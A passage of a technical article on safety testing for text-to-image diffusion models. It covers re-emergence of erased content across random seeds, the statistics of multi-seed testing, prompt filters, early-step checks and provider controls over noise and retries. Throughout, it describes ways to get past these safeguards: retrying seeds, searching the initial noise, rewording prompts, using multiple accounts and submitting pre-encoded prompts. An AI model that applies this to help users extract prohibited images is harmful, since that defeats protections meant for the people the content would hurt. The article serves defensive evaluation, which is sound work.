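The inequality also needs a failure region, so it gives no distance if no noise makes a prompt fail. But sampling can't confirm that the region is empty. If randomly drawn noise failed 1 time in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random seeds would find no failures about nine times in ten. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* acknowledges that its own tests could have missed extremely rare failing noise.

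### Close noise does not guarantee similar images

The distances in the table are between noise arrays. They hold for any generator, but they don't show how much the image changes. To limit that change, Fawzi and colleagues assume the generator is smooth, meaning that the image never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the noise. A noise change of 3.72 units then changes the image by at most $3.72L$. The prohibited image may look almost the same as the harmless one if $L$ is small, or completely different if $L$ is large. Because the bound measures numerical differences, even a change it counts as small may be obvious to a person.

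In current diffusion models, small changes to the starting noise change the picture gradually in some regions and abruptly in others. Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues tested a model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a deterministic sampler in *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* (2025). They drew three noise arrays, blended them in varying proportions and generated 60,000 pictures from the blends, then repeated this with two more sets of three. The pictures changed gradually across large regions, but at the borders between regions, changing the blend by one part in 100,000 could turn a mountain into a lion. Magnifying a border showed more borders inside it, down to the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

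Lobashev and colleagues think such jumps arise because natural images fall into separate groups while Gaussian noise is continuous, so the generator has to stretch the noise very strongly somewhere between the groups. Their prompt asked only for a detailed, high-quality picture, so a mountain and a lion both satisfied it. A more specific prompt leaves fewer subjects to switch between, so such jumps may be rarer in ordinary use. Still, one clean picture is weak evidence that arrays close to such a border are safe. The borders also make a search harder, because a safety score that jumps erratically is a poor guide to which array to try next.

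Prompts complicate the assumption of smoothness further. Fawzi and colleagues noted that a conditional generator, one that also receives a description of what to make, can count as non-smooth because it behaves like a separate generator for each description. Zhang and colleagues solved this by treating each class of image separately. If class $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the images and the classifier errs on a share $R_i$ of that class, the share of images within a distance $\varepsilon$ of an error is at least

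$$\sum_i p_i\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(R_i)+\frac{\varepsilon}{L_i}\right)-\delta$$

Here $L_i$ limits how fast images of class $i$ change with the noise, and $\delta$ allows for a small share of noise arrays where that limit fails. For example, if the classifier errs on 5% of every class, $\varepsilon$ equals $L_i$, and $\delta$ is negligible, then about 26% of images are within $\varepsilon$ of an error. The same calculation could apply to a text-to-image model, with prompts in place of classes.

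Zhang and colleagues then used generators of handwritten digits and of ten kinds of photograph, and found that this geometry explains only part of classifiers' weakness. With changes of size 2, the best classifier they trained was right on 49.1% of the photographs, while the bound would have allowed 81.8%. They concluded that earlier claims that such errors are inevitable don't apply to real images. When they allowed only changes that the generator itself could produce, the classifiers did much better and came closer to the bound. This test is more relevant to a user who controls only the noise, although a failed search may have made some pictures look safer than they were.

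Other work on image classifiers reached similar conclusions. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) found that geometry was not the only cause of their errors. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) concluded that it was not even an important one. It estimated that the best possible classifier could withstand small changes on more than 93.7% of images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that a realistic limit on robustness must account for the images' labels as well as their distribution.

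These replies concern natural photographs, whose exact distribution is unknown. But a diffusion model's starting noise is Gaussian by design, so the figure of 3.72 units still holds when 1 in 10,000 noise samples produces a failure. The replies do leave open the possibility of better output classifiers, which could make failures rarer and so make retrying much slower.

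## Testing safety across many seeds

To calculate the risk from retrying, a provider needs to know how often each prompt fails, which requires running each prompt with many seeds. Many published safety tests use one seed per prompt. Such a test can estimate the average failure rate quite well and still misclassify many individual prompts.

### A test procedure

1. Choose the prompts before seeing any results, and sort them into groups such as harmless requests and attempts to get prohibited content. The mix largely determines the average. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, used 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones. One of their models gave unsafe images for 0.9% of the harmless prompts and 22.8% of the adversarial ones, so its overall rate of 20.6% mostly reflects how many adversarial prompts the test contained.
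2. Draw the seeds at random, for example 20 per prompt, and record them. Avoid seeds that the developer used while building the safeguards, since the safeguards may work unusually well on those. To compare two versions of a system, use the same seeds for both.
3. Generate the images with the settings that customers get, including the sampler, the number of steps and all filters. Keep the images that the output classifier blocks, because they show how often the generator fails before the classifier steps in.
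4. Label every image with a classifier that played no part in training the generator or filtering its output. Set the score that counts as a failure in advance.
5. Have people check a sample of both flagged and unflagged images without seeing the classifier's labels.
6. Report the per-image and any-seed failure rates for each group of prompts, along with the number of seeds.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, give formulas for both rates. Let $b_{i,k}$ be 1 if prompt $i$ with seed $k$ gives a prohibited image and 0 if it doesn't. With $N$ prompts and $K$ seeds each,

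$$R_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} b_{i,k} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{k}\, b_{i,k}$$

The maximum in the second formula is 1 if any of the prompt's images fails. Xue and colleagues took prompts from the public benchmark I2P and made 10 images per prompt. With no added defence, FLUX.1 Dev had a per-image failure rate of 24.7% and an any-seed failure rate of 54.0%. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the rates were 45.7% and 77.8%.

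The any-seed rate can only stay the same or rise as a tester adds seeds, so a rate from 10 seeds isn't comparable with one from 20. False alarms also inflate the rate. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless images, and its mistakes are independent, about 18% of prompts that produce only harmless images will have at least one flagged image among 20. Reviewers can correct for this by checking each failed prompt's flagged images until they find one that is actually harmful.

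### One seed against twenty

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* compares the two kinds of test directly. The study ran 200 random prompts from the nudity section of Six-CD, a benchmark for concept erasure, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It tested the original model, eight erasure methods, and SAFREE, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and steers the encoded prompt away from unsafe content.

For each method, the researchers generated one image per prompt with the benchmark's fixed seed and 20 with random seeds, for totals of 200 and 4,000 images. The Open-NSFW2 classifier scored every image from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a failure. The researchers then excluded the prompts that had failed with the fixed seed. The re-emergence rate is the share of the remaining prompts' random-seed images that failed.

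| Method | Images that fail, fixed seed | Images that fail, 20 seeds | Re-emergence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| FMN | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| SAFREE | 41.0% | 35.9% | 31% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| EAP | 32.5% | 28.6% | 25% |
| MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% |
| RECELER | 19.5% | 17.3% | 12% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| ACE | 14.0% | 12.3% | 4% |
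| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

The fixed seed gave a fair estimate of the average, always within about five percentage points of the 20-seed result. It was much less reliable for individual prompts. UCE passed 129 of the 200 prompts with the fixed seed, but a quarter of the images those prompts produced with other seeds contained nudity.

ESD is a better example of a hidden failure than FMN, although FMN's 55% re-emergence rate is the most striking result for a protection method. FMN failed on 76% of prompts with the fixed seed, so even a one-seed test would have rejected it, and its re-emergence rate is based on only the 48 prompts that passed. A tester might have accepted ESD, because 172 of its 200 prompts passed, but 7% of the new images from those prompts failed. If the same 20 seeds supplied both ESD figures, the 28 prompts that failed with the fixed seed also failed on about 48% of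 their new images. Testing with a single seed therefore helps find the worst prompts, but it can't show that the others are safe.

SalUn's low rate came with the worst image quality in the comparison. Its FID was 23.0, compared with 17.8 for the original model. Its CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell from 0.247 to 0.200.

The study doesn't report an any-seed failure rate, and readers can't calculate one from its other figures. ESD's 510 failed images could have come from as few as 26 prompts or from all 200. If they came from 26, a provider might deal with the problem by blocking a few kinds of request. If they came from all 200, a user willing to retry could get a failed image from any of the prompts.

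Average failure rates with one seed and with 20 were also close on newer models. On FLUX.1 [dev], the erasure method EraseAnything failed on 24% of images with the fixed seed and 25% with 20 seeds. The study gives no re-emergence rates for these models, so it is unclear whether results for individual prompts change as often between seeds.

All 20 seeds were random, and nobody adjusted the noise to bring the erased content back. The results therefore cover only users who retry with random seeds. A user who can supply the initial noise could search for noise that restores the content, and may succeed more often than these rates.

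### Why the average can stay still while prompts change

Friedrich and colleagues measured how much the average depends on the seed. They trained a generator with 1.2 billion parameters five times on each of two datasets, one with 1.21% unsafe images and one from which they removed every image their classifier flagged. Each run had its own training seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. Each of the ten models then made 10,000 images with each of five generation seeds, for a total of 500,000 images.

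For the models trained on the unfiltered data, all 25 unsafe rates fell between 20.6% and 22.9%, and changing the generation seed never moved any one model's rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Three of the five models trained on filtered data were about as steady. Of the other two, one ranged from 11.4% to 19.6% and the other from 11.4% to 19.9%.

With 10,000 images, swings of eight points are far too large to be sampling luck, but they may reflect an error in the published results. In both sets of 25, the five rates for the first training seed are identical to the five for the first generation seed. This is very unlikely to be chance, and the paper does not explain it. Until someone repeats the experiment, it supports only the limited conclusion that the average usually changes little between generation seeds but may not always do so.

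A steady average is what statistics would predict even if individual prompts change a lot. Suppose prompt $i$ fails with probability $r_i$, each of $N$ prompts produces one image, and the noise for each is independent. The measured average then has a standard deviation, or typical error, of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i(1-r_i)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\bar r(1-\bar r)}{N}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the true average. For 10,000 prompts and an average of 21%, this is at most 0.4 percentage points. If a new seed makes some safe prompts fail, it will also make roughly as many failing prompts safe. With only 200 prompts and an average of 14%, the typical error can reach 2.5 points, so differences of a few points between the one-seed and 20-seed columns are unsurprising.

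Another experiment by Friedrich and colleagues shows both effects in one model. They ran 256 of their test prompts with 16 seeds each on a model trained on filtered data. On average, 15.6% of the images were unsafe, but 57% of the prompts produced no unsafe images, 40% produced them with some seeds, and 2% produced them with every seed. The any-seed failure rate was about 43%, nearly three times the per-image rate. If every prompt had failed 15.6% of the time, about 93% of prompts would have failed at least once in 16 tries.

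Images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, which widens the margin of error. Friedrich and colleagues give a 95% margin of 1.1 percentage points, which matches a calculation that treats all 4,096 images as independent. For a new set of similar prompts, the margin would be at least 2.2 points. Adding prompts makes the average more precise, while adding seeds for the same prompts helps much less.

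### How many seeds a clean result needs

Suppose a prompt gives no prohibited images in $n$ random seeds. If its true failure rate is $r$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a prompt produces no unsafe images across 20 seeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 13.9%. A prompt that fails on one image in eight could therefore pass a 20-seed test, and one with a 1% failure rate would pass about 82% of the time. For larger tests, the limit is approximately $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of seeds.

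The retry formula gives how many seeds must all produce clean images for a tester to rule out a chosen failure rate. This is the same number of tries that would give a user a 95% chance of getting at least one unsafe image at that rate.

| Upper limit on the failure rate | Clean seeds for one prompt | Clean seeds per prompt for 200 prompts together |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 79 |
| 5% | 59 | 162 |
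| 1% | 299 | 826 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8,290 |

The numbers in the last column are larger because testing more prompts makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. If all 200 prompts had a true failure rate of 1%, about 10 of them would show no failures in 299 seeds. To be 95% confident about every prompt at once, the tester can divide the permitted 5% error by 200, which raises the number of seeds per prompt to 826.

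Testing soon takes too long to be practical. At ten seconds per image, 2,995 seeds for one prompt take a little over eight hours on one machine. Testing 200 prompts this way takes more than two months, even without the stricter standard in the last column.

A tester can save time by running every prompt with 20 seeds first, then using most of the remaining runs on the prompts that matter most, such as those whose images came close to the failure score and those that request the most harmful content. The second round should also include some randomly chosen prompts, in case the first-round results were misleading. It needs new seeds, because the tester chose the prompts partly by their results on the old ones.

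Combining the results of all prompts gives a much lower limit, but it applies to their average failure rate. If 200 prompts produce 4,000 images without a failure, the 95% limit on that average is about 0.075%. One prompt could still fail on 14% of its images while the others never fail, since 14% divided by 200 is only 0.07%. A provider should not quote the lower figure as though it applied to each prompt.

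Testing each prompt with many seeds also doesn't show whether other prompts are safe. If the 200 prompts are a random sample of one kind of request and none fails, up to 1.5% of such requests could still fail the same 20-seed test. That limit doesn't apply to prompts written to get past the safeguards.

If some images fail, the tester can instead calculate an exact binomial limit on the failure rate. One failure in 20 seeds gives a 95% upper limit of 21.6%, compared with 13.9% for no failures. The limit is meaningless if the tester repeats the test until a batch has no failures and reports only that batch.

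### When random seeds are not enough

Testing random seeds is suitable if users can only retry or choose an integer seed, but it is not enough if they can supply, blend or adjust the initial noise, or download the weights. Even if 2,995 seeds produce no failures, a prompt's true failure rate could be just under 0.1%, and about half of all noise arrays could then lie within 3.1 units of a failure.

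Safeguards that do equally well on random seeds can also differ greatly against an attacker who searches for inputs that defeat them. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, ESD and ACE failed on almost the same share of random images, but an automated attack with access to the model's weights succeeded 76.4% of the time against ESD and 2.8% against ACE. An attack without that access succeeded 45.7% of the time against ESD and 0.2% against ACE. Both attacks searched for prompts, not noise, so these figures don't measure the risk from noise search.

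The study also cites 2025 work by Rusanovsky and colleagues, who recovered erased content from initial noise about as likely as ordinary samples, so a provider can't count on such noise looking unusual.

If users have any control over the noise, the provider should authorise testers to search for noise that produces unsafe images. The testers need at least the same controls and feedback as the best-equipped user. For an open-weight model, they need the weights and enough computing time to use them. For a hosted model, the provider may have to exempt their accounts from automatic suspension and test separately how quickly its monitoring would have stopped the testers.

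The authorisation should state in writing which content the testers may try to produce, who may see it, and when they must delete it. Some content is illegal to generate even for a test. Friedrich and colleagues say they could not legally train or evaluate models on such material. Testers can use a harmless stand-in, as Creţu and colleagues did, but a defence that blocks the stand-in may not block the real content.

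The most useful results are the share of starting arrays from which a search succeeded within a fixed number of images, and how many images it needed. Testers should also generate the same number of images from random seeds. If random seeds produce no unsafe images in 5,000 attempts and a search regularly succeeds within 100, restricting access to the noise would remove much of the risk. If random seeds work as well as the search, letting users control the noise adds little risk, at least with the search methods tested.

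The classifier that guides the search must not also judge its results, because a search tends to find images that this classifier gets wrong. People should confirm the successes. A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one because the method may have got stuck. Testers should therefore use more than one method and many starting points.

### Signs of a misleading test

Researchers still often test with one fixed seed. For instance, *InGuard* (2026), which proposes a safeguard that works inside the generator, made all its images with seed 42. It compared five generators on 2,400 prompts for pornographic content, and a classifier flagged between 30.5% and 76.9% of the images, depending on the generator. With that many prompts, one seed is enough to distinguish generators whose rates are that far apart. But it can't show how many of the prompts that gave a clean image would give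 an unsafe one with a different seed.

A report that doesn't name its classifier is hard to interpret, because the choice can change the failure rate severalfold. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* includes results from two classifiers, NudeNet and Open-NSFW2, and from five human annotators:

| Method | NudeNet | Open-NSFW2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.5% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| UCE | 17.2% | 33.5% | 49.7% |
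| EAP | 9.9% | 28.6% | 37.0% |
| RECELER | 6.3% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| ESD | 5.3% | 12.8% | 24.0% |

The annotators labelled 2,000 images per method, from 100 prompts with 20 seeds each. These prompts were a separate random draw, so some of the gap may come from the prompts rather than the labels. Even so, a provider that relied on NudeNet alone would have estimated ESD's failure rate at about a fifth of what the annotators found. The methods rank in the same order in all three columns, so automated labels are more trustworthy for comparing methods than for estimating how often each one fails. Friedrich and colleagues similarly found that four classifiers gave rates that differed by about a factor of two for the same images.

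Using the same classifier for training and grading is also risky because the generator may learn to avoid what the classifier detects without avoiding the content itself. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* used NudeNet to help train new versions of several methods, then graded them with NudeNet, Open-NSFW2, and people. For RECELER, failures fell by 59% when graded by NudeNet, 53% by Open-NSFW2, and only 34% by people. For ESD, they fell by 56% when graded by NudeNet and 89% by people. The shared classifier therefore did not consistently exaggerate the improvement, but showing this required independent graders.

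Reporting only averages can make a defence look better than it is. Xue and colleagues tested SAeUron, a method that alters the generator's internal features. On FLUX.1 Dev, it lowered the per-image failure rate from 24.7% to 21.0% but raised the any-seed failure rate from 54.0% to 57.3%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the per-image rate fell from 45.7% to 39.6%, while the any-seed rate rose from 77.8% to 84.1%. Fewer images failed, but the failures were spread over more prompts, so a user who tried each prompt ten times could get a prohibited image from more prompts than without the defence.

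## Filtering prompts and restricting the seed

A provider can test prompts across many seeds to learn which prompts fail and how often. If it runs its own model, it can act on the results without retraining the model. It can refuse certain prompts, stop generating some images after a few denoising steps, or prevent users from choosing the noise.

### Judging the text alone

*SafeGuider* describes a prompt filter that reuses the generator's own text encoder. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, it works as follows:

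1. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adds a marker after the last one. It then turns each position into 768 numbers.
2. The filter takes only the 768 numbers at the end marker.
3. A small neural network with three layers turns them into a safety score between 0 and 1.
4. If the score is above 0.5, the prompt goes to the generator unchanged.
5. Otherwise, the software looks for words to remove, keeping the six most promising versions in each round. It aims for a score of at least 0.8 and a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original prompt. The generator then works from the words that remain.

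The end marker is useful because the encoder gathers the meaning of the whole prompt there. When the researchers plotted these numbers, the prompts formed three clusters: harmless captions, harmful requests in innocent-sounding words, and prompts with odd strings of symbols that steer the generator.

The researchers trained the network on about 80% of 19,860 prompts, of which 9,275 were harmless captions and the rest came from two collections of attacks. They tested it on the remaining fifth and on prompts from five other sources. The filter let through 0.01% to 5.48% of the harmful prompts, depending on the source. It wrongly flagged 0.70% of the harmless captions from the training source and 0.15% of those from one of the five other sources.

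The table compares filters on sexual prompts from two of the new sources. Researchers collected the I2P prompts from online communities, while a program optimised the P4D prompts to get past safeguards.

| Filter | I2P prompts missed | P4D prompts missed | Harmless captions refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuider | 5.48% | 0.46% | 0.15% |
| GuardT2I | 25.46% | 11.01% | 47.66% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 25.00% | 14.68% | 35.13% |
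| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 82.00% | 35.32% | 0.15% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.00% | 70.18% | 1.00% |

GuardT2I and the NSFW Text Classifier refused so many harmless captions that few services could use them at these settings. The two commercial tools may have improved since the test, for which the researchers consulted the tools' documentation in 2024. SafeGuider's lowest miss rate, 0.01%, probably means it missed none of the prompts. Several other filters' results on the same sexual prompts are consistent with a set of 243, and even with no misses in 243 prompts, the true miss rate could be as high as 1.2%.

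The researchers also attacked their own filter using full knowledge of how it works. Their best attempt raised the share of P4D prompts that produced harmful images only from 0.46% to 1.84%, because most prompts lost their harmful meaning once they were altered enough to pass. The researchers could also bypass the filter by changing the encoded prompt directly, but they discounted this attack because no text would produce such an encoding. This reasoning fails if the software also accepts prompts that the user has already encoded, as some image software does, so a provider should turn that option off.

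Ordinary captions are an easy test for false refusals. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a harder one, 1,600 prompts from OVERT, a benchmark of harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. The NSFW Text Classifier refused 38% of them, GuardT2I 26% to 33%, and a third text filter, Latent Guard, 14% to 16%. The paper did not test SafeGuider, so that filter's 0.15% false refusal rate may not hold for a medical illustrator or a swimwear shop.

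SafeGuider's rewriting makes such mistakes less annoying because the user still gets a picture, but it is less safe than a refusal. On six sets of sexual prompts, rewriting reduced detected nudity by 82% to 93%, whereas refusing the flagged prompts would have prevented any images from being generated from them. The image generated from a rewritten prompt also still depends on the noise.

### One verdict for every seed

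A text filter doesn't receive the noise, so it either blocks every image from a prompt or leaves the prompt's failure rate unchanged. If it refuses a prompt, the user has to change the wording, because changing the seed won't help. If each new wording had an independent 5.48% chance of passing, 13 wordings would give an even chance that at least one passes. Rewordings of the same request are similar, so a filter that blocks one will often block the next. But a user who learns from each refusal may need fewer attempts.

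The same property makes the filter useless against an acceptable prompt that gives a prohibited image from some seeds, because even a perfect text filter would pass the prompt every time. One model that Friedrich and colleagues tested gave unsafe images for 0.9% of harmless prompts. If a single prompt fails at that rate, a user who tries 77 seeds has an even chance of getting at least one unsafe image.

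One way to deal with such prompts is to generate an image first and rewrite the prompt only if a nudity detector flags the image, as *DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) proposes. The method adds twelve tokens to the end of the prompt. It chooses them by generating trial images and favouring tokens whose images look more like 25 safe reference images from the same system and less like 25 unsafe ones. In tests with four generators, four existing defences and four sets of attack prompts, the average share of prompts that gave an unsafe image fell from 32.9% to 18.8%.

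Each rewrite takes 180 trial images of four denoising steps each. That is 720 steps, more than 14 times as many as a 50-step picture takes. Zhang and colleagues used the same detector to trigger the rewriting and to grade the results. The detector therefore flagged all of the remaining 18.8%, and a provider could block those images. The main benefit of rewriting is that more users get an acceptable picture instead of a refusal.

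### Checking the first denoising steps

A provider can also check an image while it is forming. After a few steps, the array reflects both the prompt and the noise, and because the composition forms early, it may already show roughly what the final image will look like.

Li and colleagues built a check of this kind, CSTI, on a calculation that many generators already perform. At each step, the network runs twice on the same array, once with the prompt and once without it. The sampler then exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely, a technique known as classifier-free guidance. CSTI takes activations, which are intermediate numbers inside the network, from both runs and subtracts them:

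$$D_t = H_t^{p} - H_t^{\varnothing}$$

Here $H_t^{p}$ stands for the activations at step $t$ with the prompt, and $H_t^{\varnothing}$ for those without it. The activations are grouped into channels. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, CSTI records each channel's average difference and root mean square difference, which measures the size of the differences regardless of sign. It combines these values into a risk score with a linear formula and decides once, after step 15.

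Li and colleagues fitted a separate detector for each generator and each kind of content, using 144 examples of the content and 256 harmless ones. To decide how high a score should stop an image, they scored another 200 harmless prompts, $s_1$ to $s_{200}$. CSTI stops an image with score $s$ if

$$\frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{201} \le 0.075$$

The rule stops the image if 14 or fewer of the 200 harmless prompts scored at least as high. If customers' harmless prompts resemble those 200, it should wrongly stop at most 7.5% of them on average. In the tests, it stopped 4.2%.

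To compare CSTI with other methods, Li and colleagues set each to stop 5% of harmless prompts. Across eight sets of harmful prompts, CSTI caught an average of 92.4% to 95.8%, depending on which of five generators it monitored. Its lowest rate on any one set was 78.4%. Stopping after step 15 cut the time spent on a blocked request by 61% to 72%. After training on 200 prompts from the OVERT benchmark, CSTI wrongly stopped 5.3% of OVERT prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

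These results don't show how CSTI performs across seeds. Its decision depends on both the prompt and the seed, but Li and colleagues counted a detection as correct if the prompt came from a harmful set, whether or not the picture would have been harmful. They also reported no results for the same prompt with different seeds.

Suppose a check misses 5% of cases, and the generator always produces prohibited content for the prompts being tested. If the misses depend only on the prompt, 95% of prompts stay blocked however often the user retries. If they depend only on the noise, every prompt has a 5% chance of getting through on each try, so the chance of at least one success in 14 tries is about even. A test with one seed per prompt would show the same 5% miss rate in both cases. To tell which case applies, a tester has to run the blocked prompts again with new seeds.

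CSTI also needs a generator that runs both with and without the prompt. Some fast models, such as SDXL Turbo, normally run only with the prompt.

Yu and Moon (2025), in *SP-Guard*, use a similar signal to steer the image instead of stopping it. Their method also runs the network with descriptions of harmful content in place of the prompt, then compares the direction in which each text pushes the array:

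$$P = \max_j \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{first 10 steps}} \cos\bigl(\Delta_{p,t},\,\Delta_{s_j,t}\bigr)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the network's noise estimate with a text minus its estimate without text, $p$ is the prompt, and $s_j$ is one of the harmful descriptions. The cosine measures how closely the directions for $p$ and $s_j$ match. For the rest of the 50 steps, the method pushes away from the harmful content, and it pushes harder when $P$ is higher. It pushes only where the signal for that content is strongest, which leaves more of the background intact.

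Yu and Moon tested SP-Guard on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and averaged the results of four classifiers. The share of unsafe images fell from 25.2% to 11.2% on I2P and from 78.5% to 25.5% on Ring-A-Bell, a set of attack prompts. On another set, MMA-Diffusion, it fell only from 67.3% to 48.6%. An older steering method, Safe Latent Diffusion, was safer at full strength on three of the four prompt sets. But it reduced picture quality much more, with an FID (lower is better) of 33.9, compared with 20.8 for SP-Guard and 19.4 for the unprotected model.

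Yu and Moon report no results across seeds either. SP-Guard returns an image on every attempt, so each retry gives the user another chance at an unsafe one. Nearly half of the images from one set were still unsafe, so SP-Guard needs to be followed by another check.

### Taking over the choice of noise

The prompt and early-step checks do not limit the user's control of the noise, but a provider can also restrict that control directly. The effects of this restriction are inferred from the arithmetic of retrying and from how samplers work, so a provider should confirm them on its own service.

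**Refusing supplied noise** removes the highest level of control users can have on a hosted model. They can no longer improve a noise array in small steps, but they can still choose an integer seed and reproduce their pictures. The restriction also stops people from using noise search to improve image quality or moving an exact array between machines. It fails if another feature restores this control, such as a slider that blends two seeds.

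**Drawing seeds on the server** means users can only retry. They can no longer test a new wording with the noise fixed or share a seed that worked. In the earlier example, with a 0.35% success rate per try, everyone who received the prompt would need 286 tries on average instead of one. The first person's chances don't change. The provider can still record each seed for its own investigations.

Server seeds also have to be unpredictable, because a user who could guess the next one would regain some of the control that the provider removed. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, explain that an observer can sometimes work out a random number generator's later output from its earlier output, and that the designers of PyTorch's default generator weakened a cipher to make it faster. A provider can avoid the problem by taking each seed from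 the operating system's cryptographic generator and using the faster generator only to expand that seed into an array.

**Deriving the seed from the prompt** limits even retrying. The server calculates

$$\text{seed} = F_k(p, i)$$

where $F$ is a keyed cryptographic function, $k$ is a secret key, $p$ is the prompt and $i$ is a counter. If $i$ is always 1, repeating a request gives the same image, provided that the model, settings and hardware stay the same. If $i$ can run from 1 to 4, each prompt has four possible images. The key has to be secret because anyone who knew the whole formula could calculate in advance which seed a prompt would receive.

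In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment with 16 seeds per prompt, deriving a single seed from each prompt would have cut the share of prompts that can produce an unsafe image from about 43% to about 15.6%. Those remaining prompts would fail every time and for every user, while repeating any other prompt would never produce an unsafe image. Deriving the seed from the user's account as well would stop people sharing the prompts that fail, but someone with several accounts could then try several seeds for the same prompt.

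Rewording the prompt is the easiest way around a derived seed, since even an extra space can produce new noise. The provider can ignore differences in spacing, punctuation and capital letters, but it can't account for every synonym. With four images per wording and a 0.35% success rate per image, about 50 wordings would give an even chance of success. A derived seed works well with a prompt filter, though, because every new wording has to pass the filter, and changing the seed doesn't help a prompt that the filter rejects.

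Users can also get new draws by changing other settings. For example, a user who can choose any number of steps from 1 to 50 may get many different pictures from the same noise. Derived seeds therefore work best on a service with few settings. They suit users who value repeatable results but frustrate anyone who dislikes the first picture.

If the server **adds fresh noise during sampling** and picks that noise itself, neither a chosen seed nor a supplied array fully determines the image. This slows noise search. For example, suppose one array gives prohibited images 10% of the time and another 12%. A user who learns only whether each image passed or failed would need about 3,800 images from each array to detect the difference reliably. Numerical scores would make the comparison easier.

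If the sampler adds fresh noise after the initial array, users can't reproduce an image exactly, and the provider must record that noise to recreate it. Fresh noise doesn't protect against retrying, because it doesn't necessarily lower the average failure rate. An array that produces a harmless image will do so every time with a deterministic sampler, but could fail on a later attempt with fresh noise.

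Mixing a little server noise into a submitted array before sampling helps less than the total change in the array suggests. Suppose the server noise is a tenth as strong as the user's. An array of 16,384 numbers would then move about 12.8 units in total, but typically only about 0.1 unit in any one direction. An array that started a full unit beyond a flat failure boundary would almost certainly stay beyond it.

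### Capping attempts

A cap limits the number of tries, whoever chooses the seed, without reducing reproducibility. It should count images, not requests. Used on its own, a cap has to be very strict to be effective. If each try has a 0.35% chance of producing a prohibited image, a user can have at most two tries before the overall chance exceeds 1%, and few people who make pictures for a living would accept that limit.

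Counting blocked images targets misuse better. Suppose that a user keeps repeating a prompt and the service suspends the account after $b$ blocked images. Every prohibited image that the generator makes is either blocked or missed. If the output classifier misses a share $m$ of them, independently each time, the chance that at least one gets through before the suspension is

$$1-(1-m)^b$$

With $m$ = 5% and a suspension after the third block, the user has about a 14% chance of getting a prohibited image past the classifier before being suspended. Without a limit, the user would have an even chance after 198 tries and could keep going. The generator's own failure rate doesn't affect the 14%, because a safer generator takes more tries to produce each prohibited image but the classifier still misses the same share of them.

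In the earlier example, where the generator fails on 7% of images, the third block comes after about 45 images on average. A user whose prompts never cause a block can make as many images as they like. But if the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless images, an ordinary user reaches three blocks after about 300 images. To avoid suspending such users, the provider could let old blocks expire or have a person review the account first.

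Users can get around a per-prompt cap on attempts by rewording the prompt, so the provider should also count attempts across the whole account. Users can still open more accounts, and at three blocks each, five accounts are enough for an even chance of success. Requiring a payment method or a verified phone number makes each account more expensive, but it also excludes some legitimate users. On a developer's shared account, the cap should apply to each end user.

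### Testing whether submitted noise looks random

A provider can keep accepting noise arrays but reject abnormal ones. In an array of 16,384 Gaussian numbers, the average should typically differ from zero by about 0.008, and the length should be close to 128. Checking these two values is quick and catches crude changes. For instance, scaling every number up by 10% raises the length to about 141, far outside the normal range. Other tests check the shape of the distribution or look for patterns between neighbouring numbers.

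Dahiya and colleagues show that subtle changes can pass such tests. They studied a different use of Gaussian noise, in which software repeatedly adds noise to an image to estimate how much change a classifier can tolerate. They altered a random number generator so that the noise was lopsided or had the wrong spread of values. They then checked 5,000 numbers at a time with the Shapiro–Wilk test, which assesses whether numbers follow a Gaussian distribution.

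A very low p-value from the test means that Gaussian noise would rarely look so unusual. The most heavily altered noise had a p-value of about $10^{-44}$, so the test easily rejected it. But the subtlest version passed, because its p-value of 0.045 was above the usual rejection limit of 0.01, even though it made some images seem up to six times more robust than they were.

Tests of the generator's raw bits had a similar weakness. The US standards agency NIST recommends at least 100 bits for three of the tests in its suite for random number generators, but Dahiya and colleagues found that those three reliably detected the subtlest changes only with more than 100,000 bits. An image service that receives finished Gaussian numbers can't run these tests on the raw bits. For Gaussian noise, Dahiya and colleagues suggest running several other tests on about 100,000 numbers, roughly six times as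 many as a Stable Diffusion array contains.

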